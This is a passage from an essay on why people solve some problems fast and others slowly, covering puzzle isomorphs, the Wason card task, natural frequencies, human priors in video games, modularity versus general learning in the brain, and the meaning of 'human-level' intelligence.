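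The best move is 6. It stops your opponent from completing 5 + 4 + 6, and it lets you win next turn with either 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or 7 (2 + 6 + 7). This is much easier to see if we write the numbers in a square with the rows 8-1-6, 3-5-7 and 4-9-2. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15 and, as the University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* points out, no other three numbers do, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. You hold two opposite corners, and taking a third gives you two open lines, a trap that many children know.

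Two problems have the same structure if renaming the parts of one turns it into the other. A computer with a list of the eight winning triples would play tic-tac-toe and its numerical version in the same way. In a passage that appears in ideonexus' *Numerical Tic-Tac-Toe*, the psychologist John Michon expected people to find the games different, because the numerical version requires adding and subtracting and tic-tac-toe requires a picture of the board. If he is right, people can solve some problems at a glance and find others with the same logical form hard.

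### Monsters and globes

Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon (1985) measured how large such differences can be, using disguised versions of the Towers of Hanoi. In one version, three monsters of different sizes each hold a globe, and the player has to change the sizes of the globes until each monster has one that matches its own size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules, which amount to this:

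- The player may change only one globe at a time.
- If two globes have the same size, the player may change only the larger monster's.
- The player may not change a globe to the size of a larger monster's globe.

The monster problem is the three-disk puzzle in another form. Each monster corresponds to a disk (the largest monster is the smallest disk), and each globe size corresponds to a peg. Hayes and Simon had already found in 1977 that people took less than two minutes on average with the disks but about half an hour with the monsters (recounted in Lewis and Spoor, 1993, *Thinking With a Mouse*). When the monsters passed globes to one another instead of changing the globes' sizes, people took about half as long. In the 1985 study, the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the original puzzle, which was the easiest.

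Half an hour is surprisingly long for such a small problem. The monsters and globes have only 27 possible arrangements, with 81 possible changes between them. Someone who spent ten seconds checking each change against the rules could map the whole puzzle in less than 14 minutes.

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the difference to how much people had to keep in mind. Checking a move can mean comparing two globes. This is quick when one monster holds both, but when different monsters hold them, the player has to remember one globe while looking at the other. When globes change size, she also has to imagine the new size before comparing it. In a separate test, people judged whether single moves shown briefly on a screen were legal, and they took longer when they had to imagine more things.

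These delays on single moves were too small to explain the whole difference. People who were struggling to remember the rules also could not plan two moves ahead, so at first they made slow moves that brought them no nearer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they went almost straight to the solution in about a minute, at much the same speed in every version.

Lewis and Spoor disagree that memory is the main obstacle. They argue that people can easily imagine an object moving but not one that keeps changing size, because real objects rarely do. In their experiment, students who could change the globes on a display with a mouse solved the monster puzzle in about half the time that others took with pencil and paper. A display also helps memory, but in the 1985 study, people who had a physical model with inflatable globes took 19 minutes, while those without it took 14. Lewis and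 Spoor think the model failed because its valves were slow to work, which kept people from trying out changes freely. Their own paper-and-pencil group had only six people, which is too few to settle the matter.

Some forms of a problem are easier because they remove the need to remember a rule. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, describe a version of the puzzle with cups of coffee, in which one of the forbidden moves would spill coffee in front of a customer, so nobody has to memorise a rule against it. They also note that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. Familiarity with Arabic numerals is probably only part of the reason, since the place of each digit also shows its value, and the school method of multiplication depends on that.

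People rarely notice that two versions of a problem are the same. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three versions, and only two people could accurately describe the similarity. Participants still got faster from one version to the next, which suggests that they had learned general habits for solving such puzzles rather than how to translate one version into another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on one version did not help people on their first attempt at another, but it clearly helped by their third.

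### Wason's four cards

In 1966, the psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the most famous puzzles in research on reasoning. In one variant, each of four cards has a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides show 3, 8, blue and red. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has an even number on one side, it is blue on the other"?

The answer is the 8 and the red card, because only a card with an even number and a colour other than blue would break the rule. Most people choose the 8 and the blue card, or the 8 alone. In Wason's experiments, fewer than one person in ten got it right.

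Now suppose each card describes a person in a bar, with an age on one side and a drink on the other. The cards show 16, 25, beer and soda, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be over 18. Most people correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) tried a similar rule on American students, about three quarters got it right, while none solved the abstract version.

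An obvious explanation is that students know about drinking laws. Leda Cosmides (1989) tested this with invented customs, such as a tribe's rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three quarters of people chose the right cards when the story presented cassava as a treat reserved for married men, who have tattoos, but only about a fifth did when the same sentence described who lived where the plant grew. She proposed that people have evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

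She also reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, one should then check the men with tattoos and the men who are not eating cassava. But most people still checked the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava, who might be cheating. This is good evidence that people were looking for cheats rather than reasoning more logically. It also means the social version is not quite the same problem. People take a social rule as given and look for anyone who breaks it, whereas in the abstract version they have to find out whether the rule is true.

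#### Relevance and information

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) proposed that people choose whichever cards seem relevant to the rule as they understand it, which would explain the results without a cheat detector. On this account, people do well when the story brings the forbidden combination to mind and gives them a reason to care about it. To test this, Sperber and his colleagues told people about a machine that had misprinted some cards, putting a 6 on the front without the required E on the back. More than half chose correctly, although the cards had only numbers and letters and nobody was cheating.

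Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) questioned whether the usual answer is a mistake. They suggested that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger pack and choose those that should be most informative about the rule. For example, a hundred people ate at a restaurant. Ten had the oysters, and twenty fell ill. Either everyone who had the oysters fell ill, or the oysters had nothing to do with it, and both possibilities seem equally likely. The table gives the average information from asking one person.

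| Whom you ask | Matching card | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who had the oysters | 8 | 0.61 bits |
| Someone who fell ill | Blue | 0.15 bits |
| Someone who stayed well | Red | 0.05 bits |
| Someone who had no oysters | 3 | 0.01 bits |

Asking someone who fell ill is more useful than asking someone who stayed well. Half of those who fell ill would have eaten the oysters if the oysters were to blame, compared with one in ten if they weren't. The order in the table matches how often people choose the corresponding cards. So the popular choice of the 8 and the blue card would be sensible if the cards came from a large pack in which even numbers and blue backs were both uncommon. But Wason's rule covered only the four cards on the table, and turning over the blue card can't reveal a violation. Oaksford and Chater therefore explain why people might make this choice, but it is still the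 wrong answer to Wason's question.

The three accounts can each be partly right. The misprinting machine result shows that a cheat detector cannot explain everything, and the reversed rule shows that people do look for cheats when a story suggests them. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 versions of the task. General intelligence predicted performance better on versions with evolutionarily familiar themes than on arbitrary ones, which would be surprising if a separate mechanism alone handled the familiar themes.

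Although the abstract version is hard to solve, people can apparently understand the answer when they are shown it. The logician Johan van Benthem (2008) mentions a psychologist who said he had never met a participant who failed to see the logical answer once somebody explained it. This is only an anecdote, but if it is typical, people who fail the task can follow the logic but lack the right way of looking at the problem.

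### Percentages and counts

Doctors and patients often have to work out what a positive test result means. Suppose 1% of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Many people guess 70% or 80%, but the answer is about 7.8%:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

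Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) also presented the same facts as counts, which they called natural frequencies. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer. Eight of these ten test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8%. Across 15 problems of this kind, participants reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts.

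Later studies confirmed the direction of the effect, but with lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined 226 results from 35 articles and found that about 4% of people succeeded with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, which still left about three quarters failing.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that minds evolved to learn from counts of events, because our ancestors did not encounter percentages. But counts also leave less to calculate. The number 95 is already the 9.6% error rate applied to the 990 women without cancer, so the solver needs only one addition and one division and can skip several multiplications. Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) found that people also did well with chances for a single person, such as "8 chances out of 100", when these were arranged in the same way. This suggests that the arrangement matters more than whether the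 numbers describe real counts.

### A video game without its familiar cues

The puzzles with monsters and cards compare a few versions of a problem, and it is often hard to tell what makes one easier. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) changed the appearance of a game step by step to find out which kinds of knowledge make people fast. The player climbs ladders and platforms, takes a key and carries it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

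Dubey and colleagues recruited a different group of 120 players online for each version. All the versions had the same layout and the same shortest solution. The table gives the averages for the original and for the versions that changed how objects looked or how ladders worked.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
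| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
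| No visual cues to objects, their use or their similarity | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

When Dubey and colleagues rotated the game so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, players took about three minutes.

The players' routes show how they used what they knew. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because they couldn't tell by looking which block was the key and which was the door. Each block still stood out as something to investigate, except when decoy blocks covered the platforms.

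Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions (that distinct objects are worth exploring, and that similar-looking things behave alike) matter more than specific knowledge about keys and ladders. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it may appear from the table, because the versions that removed a general assumption also removed some specific knowledge. For example, replacing the recognisable objects with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoy blocks to that version added another 3.4. The difference fits the ranking but is not very large.

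#### The learning program

Players might also take longer to finish a game just because the screen is more confusing. To check this, Dubey and colleagues used a learning program that started with no knowledge of keys, ladders or monsters. They rewarded it only for finishing and for exploring whatever it could not predict. The full game was too hard for it, so they gave it a smaller one.

People finished the smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. When Dubey and colleagues replaced the pictures with unfamiliar textures, a second group needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program needed about 4 million inputs for each version. It also did about equally well when the researchers separately removed the meaning of objects, the objects' distinct appearance, and the visible difference between platforms and empty space. It took nearly twice as long only when similar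 things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built to treat a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears.

So the extra confusion on the screen does not seem to explain why people slowed down. But the test was not very sensitive, because the averages came from five successful runs of the program per version, on a smaller game than most people played.

The comparison also shows that visual knowledge explains only part of human speed. With all the visual cues removed, people took about eleven times as long, but they still finished in about 20 minutes, or 60,000 inputs at roughly 3,000 a minute. The program needed 4 million inputs for an easier game. Some of the remaining difference must come from other knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues had played the game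 hundreds of times, yet they struggled badly with a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well as hiding the visual cues. But people may also be better learners than this particular program, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The 20-minute figure is probably too low, because many players gave up before finishing, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

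Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, a robot stands near a princess, and rewards are hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Speed belongs to a problem in a particular form

These experiments make it hard to call people fast or slow at a problem without specifying how it is presented and what they already know. In terms of Levin's search, a familiar form gives the right solution a higher weight. If the solution's running time stays the same, encoding it in just four fewer bits makes the search sixteen times faster.

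A claim that people are slow at problems with the structure of the Towers of Hanoi therefore needs to specify the version of the problem and the conditions under which they solve it. Students who have just read the rules about monsters and globes, for example, take about half an hour with pencil and paper. Similarly, people solve Wason's task easily when it is about under-age drinking but not when it is about numbers and colours.

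One way the form of a problem can help is by drawing on what a particular person knows. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat asks what comes after 8, 5, 4, 9. The answer is 1, 7, 6, because the digits are in alphabetical order of their English names. Someone who writes out "eight, five, four, nine" may see this quickly, but someone who knows no English has almost no chance.

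Other forms of a problem reduce the work for anyone who uses them. Roitblat's example is the puzzle of whether one can walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. There are 5,040 orders in which to try the bridges. But a walker who enters a district by one bridge has to leave by another, so every district except those at the start and end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. All four districts have an odd number, so the walk is impossible. Replacing percentages with counts probably helps in the same way, so it would be wrong to attribute every such improvement to evolution or experience.

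The form of a problem can change people's answers as well as their speed. Roitblat describes a study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One treatment would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22% when it was described as letting 400 people die. If people understood that the two descriptions were equivalent, a method close to ideal induction should not have produced this difference.

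### Could any result count against this?

A sceptic could object that the claim about speed is now impossible to refute, because its defenders can use the representation to explain why people solved a problem quickly or slowly. This objection would be fair if the only way to tell a good representation from a bad one were to see how long people took.

Kotovsky and his colleagues largely avoided this problem. They counted the things a player must imagine to check a move, and they separately measured how long people took to learn the rules. These figures predicted which versions of the puzzle would be harder. If people had been quickest on the versions with the most to imagine, the explanation would have failed. The later computer model by Kotovsky and Kushmerick is a less convincing test. It assumes that people can hold about five items in mind, but they note that one can change this number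 to match different people.

If players had been just as quick without recognisable objects, or if the learning program had slowed down as much as they did, the game experiment would also have given Dubey and colleagues no evidence that prior knowledge was responsible. If prior knowledge is the explanation, people who practise a disguised version of the game long enough should become nearly as fast as people playing the original, but none of these studies tested this. If people still played the disguised version much more slowly after hundreds of hours, lack of knowledge could not be the whole explanation.

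The objection is more serious for the claim about reach. Whenever people fail at a problem, someone can reply that they would succeed if it were presented in a better form. This is almost always true, because any problem can be presented in a form that includes the answer. But a person who only reads out that answer has not solved the problem.

A fair test of reach would therefore have to fix the form of the problem, the training, the tools and the time limit in advance. People could translate the problem into any form they liked, but the translation would count towards their time, and nobody who knew the answer would be allowed to do it for them. Only two of 37 people could describe how the versions of the Towers of Hanoi corresponded, so we can't assume that people usually find a helpful translation without being told that one exists.

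## One learning mechanism or many specialised ones

People may find Wason's task easy when it is about under-age drinking because they have had years of practice with social rules, or because they evolved a mechanism for catching cheats. Each explanation comes from a wider theory about why the brain is fast at some things.

Massive modularity is the theory that the mind consists largely of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved by natural selection. Its best-known advocates, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, describe the mind as a "crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs" for jobs such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. In *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection* (2004), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the theory using a loose definition of a module as a part with its own function that can work or fail separately, like the tape deck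 of a hi-fi. He expects each module to operate without most of the information stored elsewhere in the mind.

Many of these modules are learning systems. A desert ant learns the distance and direction to its food by tracking its own movements and the position of the sun. Children learn grammar from the speech around them. Carruthers thinks that these tasks need different methods and that evolution therefore produced a separate learning system for each.

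The universal learning hypothesis is the opposite theory, that a largely uniform learning system acquires its specialised skills from experience. Jacob Cannell set it out in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, drawing on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same structure throughout. In his version, the only innate parts of the mind are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a few simple circuits.

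Both theories therefore allow for learning and for some innate structure. According to Cannell, they differ mainly in how much job-specific information comes from the genes and how much from experience. Carruthers would also ask whether evolution produced one learning mechanism or many.

### Arguments from design

Carruthers argues that a general-purpose learner would do worse than a set of specialised ones. It would have too many possibilities to consider, have to handle different tasks one at a time, and lack the built-in assumptions a child needs to learn a language. He also argues that no brain could run a process that had to consult everything a person believes. For example, checking a new belief against every combination of 30 old ones would take more than a billion checks.

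This is a good reason to expect the brain to limit what it considers, but modules built by experience could limit the search just as well as innate ones. A general search can also start with the most likely possibilities, as Levin's search does. Carruthers wrote that neural networks without separate, built-in parts had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Large language models have since done much more than that, although they need many more words than a child hears.

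Cannell's argument starts from the size of the human genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or 6.2 billion bits. He estimates that the brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection ends would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

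Genes must therefore build most of the brain by repeating simple patterns. But the genome has room for many specialised instructions. If only 1% of it described particular mental skills, that would be 62 million bits, enough for a thousand modules with 62,000 bits each. Cannell himself says such considerations are difficult to quantify.

### Specialised from birth or through practice

Whether the adult brain is specialised is a separate question from whether it is born that way, though the two are often confused in this debate. For example, a stroke in one part of the left visual system can leave a person unable to read, although she can still see, talk and even write. The area responsible is in nearly the same place in everyone who can read. But writing is far too recent for an innate reading module to have evolved, so this specialisation must develop as people learn to read.

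Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, of whom ten could not read and 22 had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly the reading area in their visual cortex responded to written words. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections of each child's visual cortex at five predicted where the reading area would later appear. Practice therefore seems to create the skill in a location determined by existing connections.

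Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. Anderson (2010) lists it as one of at least four theories in which the brain reuses existing circuits for new purposes.

#### Faces

Face blindness, the inability to recognise people by their faces, can follow a stroke. A patient known as W.J. developed it, but he took up keeping sheep and learned to tell them apart. Another patient, C.K., had great difficulty recognising objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. Together, the two cases suggest that the adult brain handles faces separately from other things, and not just that faces are harder to recognise.

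Adults can also lose the ability to read, which is learned, so these cases don't show that the separation is innate. A case that Martha Farah and colleagues published in 2000 is better evidence. A boy they called Adam suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16, he was still very poor at recognising faces but much less impaired at recognising objects. After 16 years of seeing faces, no other part of his brain had fully taken over the job. But Adam was only one patient, and the damage affected both sides of his brain, so it may have destroyed the areas best able to take over.

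Experience also affects which specialised areas develop. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys whose keepers always wore masks, so that the monkeys never saw a face. The monkeys developed patches of cortex that respond to hands, but not the patches that normally respond to faces. Genes may well give faces a favoured place in the brain, but in monkeys the specialised area seems to develop only if the animal sees faces.

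#### Other selective losses

Carruthers says the evidence from brain damage and developmental disorders shows, roughly, that "everything dissociates from everything else". Some children have trouble with language but little else. One man who lost most of his grammar after brain damage could still work out which part of a complicated machine had broken down.

Zerilli, in *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, offers an explanation that doesn't need traditional modules. If the brain has several copies of much the same component, each connected to different tasks, damage to one copy can disrupt one task and spare the rest. The specialisation would then be in the connections rather than the component.

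Anderson argues that widespread reuse of brain areas is incompatible with massive modularity. Ritchie and Carruthers, in *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, reply that the two are compatible for the kinds of reuse the data support. They have a point, because Carruthers always allowed modules to share parts. But this makes his theory harder to test, because the more parts the modules share, the more they resemble a single system that does many jobs.

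### Easy and hard lessons

John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they drank. Some rats later became ill, and others got an electric shock. The rats that had been ill then avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. Psychologists call this prepared learning, because the animals seem ready to learn some connections and not others.

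Primates show something similar. In experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, monkeys raised in a laboratory watched videos edited to make another monkey appear afraid of various objects. They learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit.

These results are strong evidence against a learner that starts with no preferences, but a single learner with an uneven prior could also produce them. Suppose that something harmful makes a rat ill nine times in ten, and that rats otherwise fall ill after one meal in a hundred. The table shows how sure an ideal learner would be that a taste or a light caused the illness.

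| | Before any illness | After one illness | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New taste | 10% | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Flashing light | 0.01% | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |

This learner needs one example for the taste and about three for the light, although it uses the same rule for both. Prepared learning therefore shows that evolution supplied an inductive bias, but not how many learning mechanisms it supplied. The delay that rats can tolerate between a taste and illness does favour a separate mechanism for taste. They will avoid a flavour even if they tasted it an hour or more before they became ill, but they ordinarily fail to connect a light with a shock after that long.

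#### Combining two kinds of information

Tasks that need a new combination of skills should be a good test of whether the brain has separate solvers, and Carruthers describes one such experiment. Researchers show a rat where the food is in a rectangular box, then disorient the rat and put it back. It searches the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often, because both have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. Even when a strong pattern on one wall distinguishes the corners, rats ignore it, though they can use such patterns in other situations.

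Young children make the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. Adults usually don't, unless they have to repeat a stream of speech while they search. Repeating a complicated rhythm doesn't have this effect. Carruthers concludes that language lets people combine the outputs of separate modules.

The experiment may not show such a strict separation. Amy Learmonth and colleagues (2002) found that young children did use the coloured wall in a larger room. The case of the man who had lost his grammar but could find faults in machines is also hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking across modules depends on language, though finding such faults may require only one module.

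### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

The most direct evidence for general learning comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur cut off the normal input to the part of the brain that relays sound to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into this relay instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

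Many neurons in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex did too, and were just as selective, but they were less neatly arranged. In a normal visual cortex, the preferred angle changes gradually around points called pinwheels. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 pinwheels per square millimetre there, but only 1.1 in the rewired cortex. They mapped only three normal and four rewired animals, but the difference was large.

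Such neurons would not help the ferrets much if the rest of the brain treated their signals as sounds. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes another experiment that tested whether it did. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. The animals could also tell apart stripes of different widths using the rewired side, although they saw less fine detail than normal ferrets.

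Cannell takes this to show that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. But the surgery kept signals from neighbouring points in the image roughly together, so it was a much easier test than LeCun's imaginary operation, which shuffled the fibres of the optic nerve.

### The case against cortical reorganisation

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that the brain never gives an area a truly new function. They count a change as reorganisation only if the area receives a new input and performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and there is evidence that both affect behaviour.

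The ferrets come closest to meeting these conditions. They had a new input, and when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped responding to light but still responded to sound. However, Makin and Krakauer point out that detecting a light doesn't require neurons that are selective for angles. They think the auditory and visual areas perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive, and they leave open whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

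Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth are left with lifelong disabilities, even though their brains are still developing and should have a good opportunity to reorganise. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually handles most language processing, but they use matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer note that those areas also respond to language in healthy people, so this function is not entirely new to them.

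#### Visual cortex in blind people

People who are born blind can become very fast at tasks that rely on touch, and some read Braille at 7.5 characters per second. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read it. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over this area doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that touch has taken over the visual cortex in blind people. Some higher visual areas also respond to touch and sound in sighted people, so blindness may only strengthen existing connections. They also find it suspicious that the pulses disrupted reading more over the visual cortex than over the area that normally handles touch from the reading hand. The pulses' effects may have spread to other parts of the brain.

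Roy Hamilton and colleagues (2000) reported a case that doesn't depend on magnetic pulses. A woman who had been blind from an early age lost her ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, though she could still feel the dots. This is good evidence that blind people use these areas for reading, but the damage was too large to show which area mattered or whether it was doing something new.

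Makin and Krakauer's criticism most weakens the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any job. The universal learning hypothesis holds up better for the senses, because sensory areas perform similar operations on different inputs, much as it predicts. For language and planning, nobody has done an experiment as direct as the one on ferrets.

### The g factor and the multiple-demand network

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now known as g. In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores.

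Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that people's scores on different mental tests can correlate without a general ability. Suppose the brain has 1,000 small, independent processes and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, and people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. Specialised modules could also give correlated scores if they shared something basic, such as a blood supply.

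The g factor also describes only how people differ. If everyone had an equally good general learner, that learner would contribute nothing to g, however important it was. The g factor also can't show that people are universal because, as Chollet pointed out, intelligence tests leave out tasks that nobody can perform.

Brain scans offer more direct evidence of a shared system. When people do something difficult, whether arithmetic or remembering locations, much the same parts of the frontal and parietal lobes become more active. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls these areas the multiple-demand network. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2013) scanned people doing easy and hard versions of seven tasks, and found that the network generally responded more to the hard versions. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found that damage to this network predicted how badly patients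 did at solving new problems, while damage to the language areas didn't.

So the brain probably has a system that helps with many unfamiliar problems. That system may divide a problem into steps and keep track of them while specialised areas do much of the work. The smallest region the scans can distinguish usually contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so different groups within it might handle different tasks. The seven tasks were all ones people can do, so the results don't show whether there are computable problems people could never learn to solve.

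### A slow fallback that builds fast methods

Reading is an example of how specialised mechanisms and a slow general fallback might work together. Beginners read letter by letter, so longer words take them longer. Skilled readers recognise a six-letter word about as quickly as a three-letter one. After damage to the brain's reading area, many patients go back to reading letter by letter, and each extra letter can add from a fraction of a second to several seconds.

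People also rely on the general system when they first learn a task, so "fallback" is a misleading name for it. When people learn to read, they start with the slow method, which makes possible the practice that develops the fast one. Activity in the multiple-demand network also tends to fall as people practise a task, as we would expect if more specialised circuits gradually took over.

When a specialised ability is missing, the fallback is not always good enough. Many face-blind people identify their friends by voice, hair or clothes, and may not recognise a friend who has had a haircut. They could presumably compare measurements from photographs if they had enough time, but that would be too slow for recognising people at a party.

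#### General intelligence as a composite

The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* asks whether general intelligence could be a single method that works efficiently across many fields. The alternative is a composite of narrow methods, with some way of choosing between them or making new ones. The essay argues that human intelligence looks like a composite, because people inherit specialised circuits for jobs such as seeing and speaking, and develop others by practising chess or the piano.

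Part of its evidence is that babies' perception narrows as they grow. At six months, they tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay takes this as a strong sign that people have no fully general method even for faces. However, a general learner with limited capacity would also get better at the faces it saw every day and worse at the rest. The change is therefore better evidence that experience specialises perception than that babies are born with a narrow method.

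The essay also cites the no free lunch theorems. It acknowledges that they don't strictly apply to a world with regularities, but suggests that our world may not have enough structure for one efficient method to work everywhere. The theorems can't settle this because they don't specify how much structure the world has.

A commenter on the essay distinguished composites that can create a new specialised method when they meet a new kind of problem from those that must rely on the methods they already have. The essay's author replied that they had mostly meant the first kind. A brain that can keep adding methods is still a general learner, even if it never uses a general method for the tasks it has learned.

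The composite view predicts that improvement in one field will often fail to carry over to others. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits but could still repeat only about six consonants fits this prediction well. Improving the system that builds new methods could still have wider benefits, since someone who has learned how to practise might learn many things faster.

### What each position leaves of the claim

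If massive modularity is true, it easily explains why people are fast at some problems and slow at others. The weak claim about reach still holds, since people can follow written rules whether or not their brains are made of modules. The claim about method would be false of the mind as a whole, because at best each module would approximate ideal induction within its own subject. The strong claim about reach would depend on how freely people can combine the modules' outputs. Carruthers thinks language lets people combine them to a great extent, but that doesn't show that people can reach every computable hypothesis.

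The universal learning hypothesis is the most favourable to the claim about method, because under it one learning process accounts for nearly all of the mind. Differences in the prior, the data and the amount of practice can then explain uneven speed. But Cannell's argument for reach assumes that the brain can search widely among possible programs. A uniform learner could keep making small improvements to a poor method and never find a better one. Cannell argues, fairly, that a failure to learn something in practice might reflect only limited resources, but this means that such failures can hardly ever count against his theory.

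A composite that can build new methods seems to fit the evidence best. It is consistent with the claim about speed, because problems that suit an existing method should be quick to solve, and new ones slow until practice produces a method for them. It also allows people to solve a very wide range of problems, although the claim about method could then apply only to how the brain builds and chooses its methods. The range depends on which methods a brain can build. People can learn to read without an innate module for reading, but Adam saw faces every day for 16 years and never became good at recognising them.

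## What "human-level general intelligence" should mean

People are good at drawing a short round trip through a set of dots but much worse at drawing a long one. On the first task, they easily beat the crude rule of always going to the nearest dot. On the second, according to a remark by François Chollet that Yampolskiy quotes, they do worse than the rule of always going to the farthest dot. A machine that used only these two rules would therefore be below human level on the first task and above it on the second.

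Yampolskiy also imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise his phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. The customer may feel cheated, since any pocket calculator can do the multiplication, but the company's description could still be accurate. If people are fast at some classes of problem and slow at others, "human level" is a different standard for each class.

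Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, which people can't. No computable learner can meet this standard either, because by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly. A usable definition therefore has to accept some unevenness.

### Which people?

Chess ratings show how much the meaning of "human-level" depends on which person is chosen. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. By the usual rating formula, the champion should score about 100,000 points for every point the beginner scores. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, and throughout that time they were better than some human players and worse than others.

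Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on the tasks or the resources. He calls it a sociological comparison, not a definition. He is right that the phrase is incomplete, but naming the people, the tasks and the conditions would complete it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine.

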